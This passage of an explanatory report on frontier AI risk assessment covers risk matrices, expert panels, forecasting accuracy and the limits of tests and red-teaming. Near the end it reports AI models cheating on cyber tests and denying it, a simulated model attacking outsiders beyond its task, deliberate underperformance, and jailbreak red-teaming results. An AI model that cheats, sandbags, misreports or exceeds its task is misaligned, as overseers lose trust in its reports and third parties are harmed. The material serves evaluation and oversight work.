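Real risks do not fall neatly on a line like this, so Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81. Even so, every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low. However, the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest.

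The real infections left much of the grid empty, so the researchers generated four artificial ones that fitted the same pattern. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with a risk of 3 (10 by their fitted equation) as low. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data. This is reassuring about matrices like theirs, which used logarithmic bands each covering a tenfold range, but less so about matrices with vague or open-ended categories.

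### Conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet, which a blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains with sketches of the proofs:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if the likelihood and severity of a risk rise gradually, it cannot pass from green to red without crossing another colour.
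- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes down as severity increases, but the edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical. For example, a 10% chance of losing EUR 100m has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing EUR 1bn. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge passes through both cells, so part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green risks are then larger than some red ones, which breaks weak consistency.

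A two-by-two matrix cannot meet these conditions. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can meet them in only one way, with the left column and bottom row green, the top-right cell red, and the other three cells yellow.

Many matrices in use do not follow such rules. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. It adds that there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges, so many practitioners use those in their company's guidance.

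### Why catastrophic AI risks suffer most

The rule about the bottom row is a serious problem for AI because an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would probably go in that row's most severe cell. The row contains the least likely risks, and a band such as "under 1%" extends down to zero, so every cell in the row includes risks whose expected loss is close to zero, however severe the harm. Colouring the most severe cell red therefore breaks weak consistency. But a designer who follows all Cox's conditions must colour it green, and the attack on the power grid then counts as low risk.

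The problem is worse in the highest severity band, which has no upper limit. The cell for "under 1%" and "over EUR 1bn" could include a one-in-a-million chance of losing EUR 1bn, with an expected loss of EUR 1,000 a year. It could also include a 0.9% chance of losing EUR 20 trillion, with an expected loss of EUR 180bn a year. A provider that reported only the cell would tell the AI Office almost nothing about the size of the risk.

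The likelihood and severity of AI risks are probably also negatively correlated, which is the pattern Cox warned about. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this in many fields because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. AI companies do this too when they apply their strictest safeguards to biological weapons. The worst attacks also tend to need more skill, so fewer people can attempt them.

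### Can people read a matrix?

A matrix can also mislead when readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments in which members of the British public answered questions about hypothetical flood risks. Some questions only required reading the grid, while 18 harder ones required comparing risks, for example by deciding which of two measures had reduced likelihood more.

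In the first experiment, each of 1,426 people saw one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. Average scores on the harder questions were between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who read the text, and the difference was small. People who saw a matrix did better on the easier questions, averaging about 6.8 out of 8, so most could find a risk on the grid but had trouble comparing it with another.

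The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also tested the labels. Each category represented a level five times as high as the one before. Some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups about the fivefold steps, but those who saw the labels 1 to 625 averaged 10.4 out of 18, compared with 7.6 for the others. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the labels.

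The labels mattered more than the grid. People who read a plain text with the fivefold labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, while the best result for any matrix labelled 1 to 5 was 8.4. Professional risk analysts might do better than the public, but Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, against 93% for ordinary scales. Better labels can help readers understand the categories, but they cannot correct a matrix that puts risks in the wrong order.

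Colour also biases choices between measures. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. They advise against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. They also note that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, used a matrix with the improved shape.

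Organisations can waste money by favouring measures that change a risk's colour or category. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of data theft from 9% to 1.1% removes 88% of its expected loss, or EUR 71m a year, but leaves the risk in the same cell. Cutting the chance of invoice fraud from 1.1% to 0.9% saves only about EUR 0.2m a year, but moves that risk down a category. Cox concluded that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories.

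### The case for keeping matrices

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that people like them because they are simple, have intuitive traffic-light colours, and need little or no data. They are also quick to use, which helps a provider with dozens of scenarios to consider, since a full quantitative model of one scenario can take each expert up to a month.

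A matrix also gives people from different fields a common way to discuss risk. If a virologist and a security engineer place the same scenario in different cells, they can explore why, though they may disagree only about what the categories mean. They may also choose the same cell for different reasons. The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, describes the use of matrices as very subjective, with significant variation between raters.

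Uncertain consequences are one cause of this variation. An attack might have a 90% chance of causing EUR 20m of damage and a 10% chance of causing EUR 5bn. Its most likely damage falls in the lowest of the three severity bands, its average damage of EUR 518m in the middle one, and its worst case in the highest. Three careful analysts could each choose a different band unless someone has told them which figure to use.

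The best argument for matrices is that they can quickly separate large risks from small ones. If a matrix meets Cox's conditions, every risk rated red is larger than every risk rated green. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as a tool to "inform, but not drive" decisions. The UC AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* lets University of California campuses rate AI risks from 1 to 5 but warns against relying only on a total score.

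This argument works for common risks of moderate severity, but not for catastrophic ones. A provider that set aside every risk that a matrix rates green would drop rare catastrophes along with the trivial risks. It can use a matrix to decide which ordinary risks need a closer look, but it should analyse the most severe risks in detail wherever they fall on the grid.

### Numerical bands of equal width

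One fix is to replace words and open-ended categories with numerical bands that each cover a tenfold range. The likelihood bands could be 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%, numbered 1 to 3. The severity bands could be EUR 10–100m, EUR 100m–1bn, EUR 1–10bn and EUR 10–100bn, numbered 1 to 4. Further bands can cover rarer or more severe risks.

The analyst should then add the two numbers. Each step up either scale multiplies the expected loss by about ten, so the sum indicates the loss's approximate order of magnitude. The attack on the power grid, which is the largest risk, now scores 5 (1 + 4) and moves from last place to joint first with ransomware (3 + 2). Data theft and invoice fraud each score 4.

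This repair limits the size of the errors. Each cell spans a tenfold range of likelihood and a tenfold range of severity, so two risks with the same score can differ by up to 100 times. If their scores differ by one, the matrix may still rank them in the wrong order, but only if the larger risk is less than ten times the smaller. Data theft, for example, still ranks below ransomware although its expected loss is almost seven times as high. If the scores differ by two or more, the order is always correct if the analyst has put both risks in the right bands.

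Narrower bands reduce the errors further. If each band spans a factor of about three instead of ten, risks with the same score differ by at most a factor of about ten, and reversals can't exceed a factor of about three. Numerical bands therefore solve the problem of arbitrary arithmetic and rule out very large reversals. But they require somebody to judge whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is nearer 0.1% or 0.01%, often with very little evidence.

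### Showing the uncertainty

An analyst who is unsure of the right band can mark every cell the risk might occupy. Suppose the chance of the attack on the power grid is between 0.2% and 3%, and the damage is between EUR 5bn and EUR 50bn. Under the original scoring method, the score could be either 3 or 6, which would put the risk at either the bottom or the top of the earlier table. The expected loss could be anywhere from EUR 10m to EUR 1.5bn a year.

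Stating the range avoids the false precision of a single cell and shows when the evidence is too weak to rank the risks. It does not make multiplying the category numbers any sounder, and the experts' range may be too narrow.

Checking the estimates against later events would reveal such errors. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for hazard warnings that includes a consistent way to evaluate them. Weather forecasters can use this approach because storms are common, but AI providers could use it only for frequent harms such as fraud.

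### Estimating the steps before choosing the band

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, combine numerical bands with a method borrowed from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors work through a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and the parts of society it could harm. They describe how each harm could come about, estimate the probability of each step, and record their evidence and assumptions. A simplified version of the calculation is:

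P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | capability exists) × P(harm occurs | capability misused)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a model can help somebody create a pandemic virus, a 2% chance that somebody then misuses this ability during the period under assessment, and a 5% chance that the misuse kills about 10 million people. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. (These numbers are invented.)

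The assessors then assign the result to one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range, and one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10m of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. The pandemic scenario is at the fifth severity level and gets a risk level of 6.

When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. They do not have to agree, and the final rating uses the highest revised estimate to avoid understating the risk.

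With this method, assessors multiply actual probabilities rather than category numbers, then look up the rating. It also handles rare catastrophes much better than an ordinary score does. A risk of at least 500 million deaths gets level 7 even if its probability is between one in a million and one in 100,000. An event that kills 700 people gets the same level if its probability is above 10%.

It can still put risks in the wrong order. The pandemic scenario has an expected toll of 5,000 deaths (10 million ÷ 2,000). A 20% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of 200 deaths, 1/25 of the pandemic's, but it ranks higher, at level 7 compared with level 6.

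The levels are also too broad to show some important changes. Suppose the chance of misuse in the pandemic scenario were 20% instead of 2%, which would make the overall probability 1 in 200 and the risk level 7. If better safeguards then cut the chance of misuse to 0.2%, the overall probability would fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 20,000, but the risk level would fall only to 6. This stability is useful, however, when the estimates are mostly guesswork.

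Reporting only the highest risk level can also understate the total risk from many scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level in each group so that averaging does not hide a severe risk. But if a group contains ten unrelated scenarios like the pandemic one, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, the probability that at least one occurs is about 1 in 200. That combined risk would be level 7, whereas the report would show level 6.

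Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. The spreadsheet that applies the method was still in early user testing when they published it, and its likelihood levels leave a gap between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. These are reasons to be cautious about the final risk levels. The written steps and assumptions are more useful because an outside evaluator can challenge each of them.

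Providers could reveal most of the remaining reversals by publishing the estimated probability and severity of each harm, with their ranges, beside its risk level. Readers could then calculate that the pandemic is the larger risk. This would take little extra work, because assessors have already made these estimates by the time they choose a level. The Code does not require providers to publish them, since it accepts a risk matrix in words alone.

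## How far literature, incident records and expert panels can be trusted

Someone has to supply the numbers in a risk estimate, such as a 2% chance that a person misuses a model to make a virus. Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, providers can draw on literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultation.

A market analysis helps a provider work out how much its model adds to rival models and ordinary tools, but the comparison can be misleading. If five companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing to the other four, even though together the five have changed what attackers can do. A baseline fixed at an earlier date avoids this problem, which is one merit of OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021.

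A review of training data can reveal laboratory protocols that the provider meant to remove, or signs of tampering, but it cannot show that a model lacks an ability. The model may combine information from ordinary textbooks to work out something that no single document explains.

Public consultation can reveal harms that the provider had not considered, especially to vulnerable people, and show how much risk the public would accept. It does not help estimate how often an attack on a power grid would succeed. In an interview, a specialist can identify the step where attackers usually get stuck, which helps evaluators decide what to test, but one person's opinion is a poor basis for estimating a probability.

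### Literature reviews

If three of twelve trials found that AI models gave novices a large benefit in the laboratory and nine found little or none, a reviewer could cite mainly the three or mainly the nine in an ordinary review, and every citation would be accurate.

A systematic review makes it harder to leave out studies selectively. Before looking at any results, the reviewers write down their question, the databases and search terms they will use, and the rules for including a study. Two people usually screen each study separately, then settle their disagreements. The reviewers grade every study by the same criteria and list the ones they excluded, with reasons. A reader can then repeat the search and check whether any studies are missing.

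Even a careful review misses unpublished studies, so if companies release the reassuring trials and withhold the others, it will summarise a biased sample. Reviews also become outdated quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, described uncertainty both about how AI might increase biological risk and about the tests of whether it does. The models it could cover are now at least two years old.

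Having few papers on a risk is not evidence that the risk is small, either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the whole field, warns that where it lists few problems, researchers may not yet understand the area well enough to describe them.

### Incident databases

Incident records concern real harm, so their relevance doesn't depend on how closely a laboratory test resembles real conditions. But they contain only what somebody chose to report. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and victims report 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second. Recorded attacks would rise from 200 to 400, and an analyst might blame a new AI model even though the actual number of attacks stayed the same. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that developers publicise their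 successes more than their failures.

Determining whether AI contributed to an attack is just as difficult. Investigators may recover a malicious program but not the conversation in which a model helped to write it. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual portals for tracking software vulnerabilities do not record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. If AI helped with 200 of those 400 reported attacks, and investigators could detect its role in only one in ten of those cases, AI's share in the records would be 5% instead of 50%. Reports often leave out which tools the attackers used, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

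One well-documented incident proves that a kind of harm can happen, but a count of incidents is much weaker evidence of how often it happens. A trend in that count means little unless victims have kept reporting at the same rate. The workshop suggested a neutral body to collect reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Such a body would probably receive more reports, but it would not establish which attacks involved AI.

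### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Where records are lacking, analysts turn to panels of experts. In the 1950s the American research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method, in which each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, the experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

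The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used it in a two-hour online workshop. They asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model, given the hardest Cybench task that the model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%. For each of five tasks, the experts and organisers went through four steps:

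1. **Investigate:** the experts read about the task and wrote down their own estimates and reasons (7.5 minutes).
2. **Discuss:** they looked at one another's estimates and talked about them with a moderator, to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings rather than to agree (5 minutes).
3. **Estimate:** each expert gave a final figure (2.5 minutes).
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combined the final figures mathematically.

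Under the full protocol, experts also give a three-point estimate (a best guess with a lowest and a highest plausible value) and say how confident they are in the range. An expert might say 20%, with a range of 10% to 40% and 60% confidence. To compare this with a colleague's range, the analyst can rescale both to the same confidence level. For 90%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 5% to 50%. Experts choose their own confidence level because people tend to make their ranges too narrow when asked for a 90% range.

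The workshop also showed how unreliable a small panel's estimates can be. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups with the same information, yet Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The experts as a whole thought the language models of the time raised the chance of success by only 5 to 10 percentage points. A provider's estimate could therefore depend more on which group it consulted than on the effect it wanted to measure.

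### Weighting experts by their record

An ordinary average gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, experts give a low, middle and high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers.

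The analyst then calculates two scores for each expert. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't score well overall just by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that an attacker completes a certain step. The weights on their estimates come from a simplified calibration score that counts only how many true answers fell inside each expert's ranges.

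| Expert | Estimate | Answers inside the range, out of 20 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18 | 1 |
| B | 10% | 16 | 0.18 |
| C | 30% | 12 | 0.0004 |

The plain average is 14%. The weighted average is (1 × 2 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.0004 × 30) ÷ 1.1804, or about 3%. C has almost no weight despite getting 12 answers out of 20, because a calibrated expert would almost never miss eight. If A and C had swapped records, the weighted average would be about 27%. Cooke's full method combines the experts' whole distributions, not just their best guesses.

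Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are already known, helps only if that performance carries over to the question being studied. Seed questions for a panel on sea levels can use recent ice measurements, but no comparable data exist for pandemics caused with AI. The closest substitutes are results from laboratory trials and benchmarks.

Experience in other fields suggests that the benefit of weighting experts depends on the panel. Lorenz and Fritz report that in a well-known study of ice sheets that used Cooke's method, the weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the unweighted one. Selection mattered far more in a forecasting tournament that Wilson describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A team of the ten best AI forecasting programs finished 0.26 points per question behind professional forecasters, while a team of all 274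 programs finished 12.08 points behind. Weighting can remove the many poor forecasters in a large open crowd, but a panel of hand-picked specialists probably contains fewer of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies weighting to panels of language models, using a small set of examples with known answers.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

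Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

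According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

The conditional format limited the damage from this mistake, because readers could switch from 0.3% to 1.5% without a new survey. But conditional estimates can reflect correlation as well as causation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. If a bad economy helps the opposition win, a forecast of the economy "if the opposition wins" will be gloomy even if the opposition's policies are harmless. Similarly, an AI matching virologists years early suggests that AI is advancing quickly in general. Some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect that wider progress, so blocking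 this one skill might not bring the risk back to 0.3%.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after AI had already matched the virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, compared with the earlier 1.5%. The participants were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the lower figure does not show that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that a provider should not quote 1.5% as what experts now believe.

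The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had the language models available in summer 2025. The forecasters included superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The table gives the median forecast and the actual share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

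| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models made no statistically significant difference. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the comparison between groups is uncertain.

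Forecasters have thus underestimated AI's progress on tests and assumed too readily that it helps people in practice. Wider evidence fits this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

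Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact for a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. This matters for risk analysis because the cyber risk models use Cybench to infer how much AI helps attackers.

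A provider should therefore rely on current tests to establish what models can do, and plan for new abilities to arrive sooner than its expert panel expects. A trial gives better evidence than a panel about how much those abilities help people, although Active Site's result applies only to the models used in its trial.

### The nine-expert cyber panel

The nine specialists who estimated the risk of ransomware against smaller firms were volunteers from a group of 43 that Murray and colleagues had approached. The researchers asked each expert for 50 estimates per round, covering the risk model's ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each estimate. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps at which attackers succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Superforecasters led a discussion between the two rounds.

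The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities was also greater for more capable AI. The probability estimates may have varied less partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Equally wide ranges from two experts may therefore not reflect equal doubt, though the correlations don't show who was right, because an outlier can be correct. Some experts also made simple mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline,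 and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### Language models as estimators

The simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used estimated much lower quantities than the human panel did, and they agreed with one another more. They also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when it can do everything the weaker one can.

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models more thoroughly. They hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and had a panel of simulated experts predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, two leading models were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the models weren't given the names of the agents and benchmarks, their predictions were little better than noise. The ranges they predicted were too narrow and contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the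 benchmark.

The researchers then put questions from the human studies to the simulated experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human group on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. On ransomware, the models' estimates of the payment per attack started far too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 from those who do. According to their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. The same misreading would make an estimate 70% too low. The biggest gaps in the original comparison were that large, so the misreading may explain some of them.

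Researchers can repeat a simulated panel whenever a question proves unclear or new evidence arrives, but few could reconvene a human panel each time. However, the opinions of five simulated experts are not independent. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's views, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was 4.4. Agreement among personas is therefore weak evidence, and a provider that uses this method should consult models from several developers.

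General forecasting skill is no longer the main obstacle. According to Alexander, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and in the tournament that Wilson describes, the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far on one leading benchmark are mostly short-term and rich in data. The company has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is relevant to catastrophic risk, where questions are long-term and data are poor.

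Alexander adds that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that they underestimate AI progress just as people do. Risk estimation depends heavily on both conditional questions and forecasts of AI progress. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment and might bias its answers if it recognised the exercise.

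### Can anyone judge an event without precedent?

Nobody has been able to check forecasts of pandemics caused with AI against outcomes and learn from the results, as weather forecasters do every day. Sceptics therefore conclude that a panel's probability for such a pandemic is little more than a guess. The spread of answers supports them. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasts still varied widely among the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, but the middle half of their forecasts covered a range of more than 70-fold.

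Defenders of expert panels argue, as the risk modellers do, that every alternative depends on similar judgements but hides them. When Anthropic treats a score of 0.80 on a virology task as notable, for example, somebody has judged which score should cause concern. A panel at least records its reasons and doubts.

That is a good reason to prefer a documented panel to a private decision by the provider's staff, but not a reason to believe the panel's number. Jackson and colleagues think expert judgement is increasingly used partly to make up for evaluations that do not measure what risk analysts need to know, and they warn against relying on it too heavily.

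Providers can create some of the missing feedback by asking experts to predict results that will soon be known, as Active Site did. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the results, and forecasts can converge without becoming more accurate. A provider could have its panel predict the results of every uplift study before it begins and publish how each expert did. The probability of a catastrophe would still be uncertain, but readers could see how well the people estimating it had predicted results that could be tested.

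## Whether tests and red-teaming predict what a model does in use

A trial can correct an expert panel's mistake, as Active Site's did, but every test takes place in controlled conditions. A provider needs to know what will happen in actual use, such as when criminals ask the model for help or a customer leaves it working alone overnight. How well a test result predicts this depends on the kind of test and on whether the model behaves normally during it.

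### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test to run is a set of questions whose answers a program can mark in minutes. It is better at ruling out an ability than at proving that a model can use that ability in practice, because someone else has already formulated the questions.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models because every model is given the same tasks. Most measure ability, but safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and warns that many cover very narrow topics. Many also contain questions written by language models, and these questions can be unreliable.

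An agent task gives a model tools and a piece of work to finish, such as breaking into a test computer. Success proves that the model can do that work in those conditions, but results on separate tasks are a poor guide to whether it can carry out a whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. If an attack had 32 independent steps of that difficulty, the model would complete it about once in 24,000 attempts. Yet it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. Most of the steps were evidently much easier than the exercises. Testers therefore need to include whole attacks in their tests to find out whether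 a model can complete them.

Red-teamers look for a model's worst behaviour instead of its typical behaviour. Human experts can follow up an odd answer and invent an attack that nobody has tried. An automated red-teamer, usually another language model, can make thousands of attempts cheaply, but its developers' ideas may limit the range of attacks it tries.

Human uplift trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring the quantity used in a risk model, because their results reflect the mistakes people make when they use the AI's advice.

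In a simulation, testers build an artificial setting where the model can take actions that would be harmful in reality. A second language model can simulate the computers, websites and people. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used simulations to test whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cyber exercise (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Such a test measures a propensity, but it predicts what the model does in use only if the model acts in the simulation as it would in a real setting.

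The Code also lists as methods substitute tests for subjects where the real material is classified, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A safeguard has failed if a red-teamer gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, however many other people the model refused. When ten red-teamers fail to get those instructions, the safeguard may be strong, or they may not have tried hard enough.

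If a fault does not appear in *n* independent random trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate is probably below 1%, but at a rate near 1%, a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail about 10,000 times a day. The rule also assumes random sampling, whereas attackers search for the few requests that work, then repeat and share them.

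A public competition in November 2026 shows how much red-teaming results depend on the search effort. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by the American security company Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model. A provider that hired three participants at random would have had a 40% chance of getting none who had broken one.

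Attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a person may learn from each failure or keep trying the same bad idea. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

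Testers can therefore learn more by recording how much effort a break took than by recording a pass or a fail. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. The need for several hours of expert work may stop an impulsive amateur, but it will hardly delay an organised group.

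Testing a model in one area also reveals little about its behavior in another. A team that spends a month attacking a model in English through a chat window has not tested it in Hindi, with images, or with control of somebody's email. Vanschoren argues that human red-teamers are indispensable because fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and skilled adversaries may get around the benchmarks.

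### How elicitation changes the score

The same model can get very different scores depending on how much help the testers give it. They can let it think for longer, supply better tools, improve their instructions, train it further on the task, or allow more attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts scores 89% if the testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success.

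Both figures are correct, but they apply to different attackers. A hacker who can retry unnoticed has roughly an 89% chance of success, while someone who needs months in a laboratory for each attempt has a chance closer to 20%.

The Code requires testers to match the skill of the misusers in the risk scenario, which helps to decide between such figures. Samwald and colleagues also require the testers' tools and software to match those that the provider expects real users to connect to the model. In the hospital ransomware case, the testers would have to work like a moderately skilled criminal group, giving the model ordinary hacking tools and letting it run for days. If the scenario involved a foreign intelligence service, they might have to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

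This rule is good because it prevents a provider from calling a model harmless after testing it only in a bare chat window. But the provider writes the scenarios, so one that considered only unskilled attackers would set itself an easy standard. The Code limits this problem by separately requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, including techniques to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Attackers may still find better techniques after release than any tester knew beforehand, which is one reason for the safety margin.

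### What makes a test sound

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its score reflects the skill or behaviour the testers meant to measure. Cheating undermines this because a model that gets the answer by a shortcut receives credit for a skill it has not shown. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI found cheating in cyber tests by each of the five leading models it checked, and that most did not admit it when questioned.

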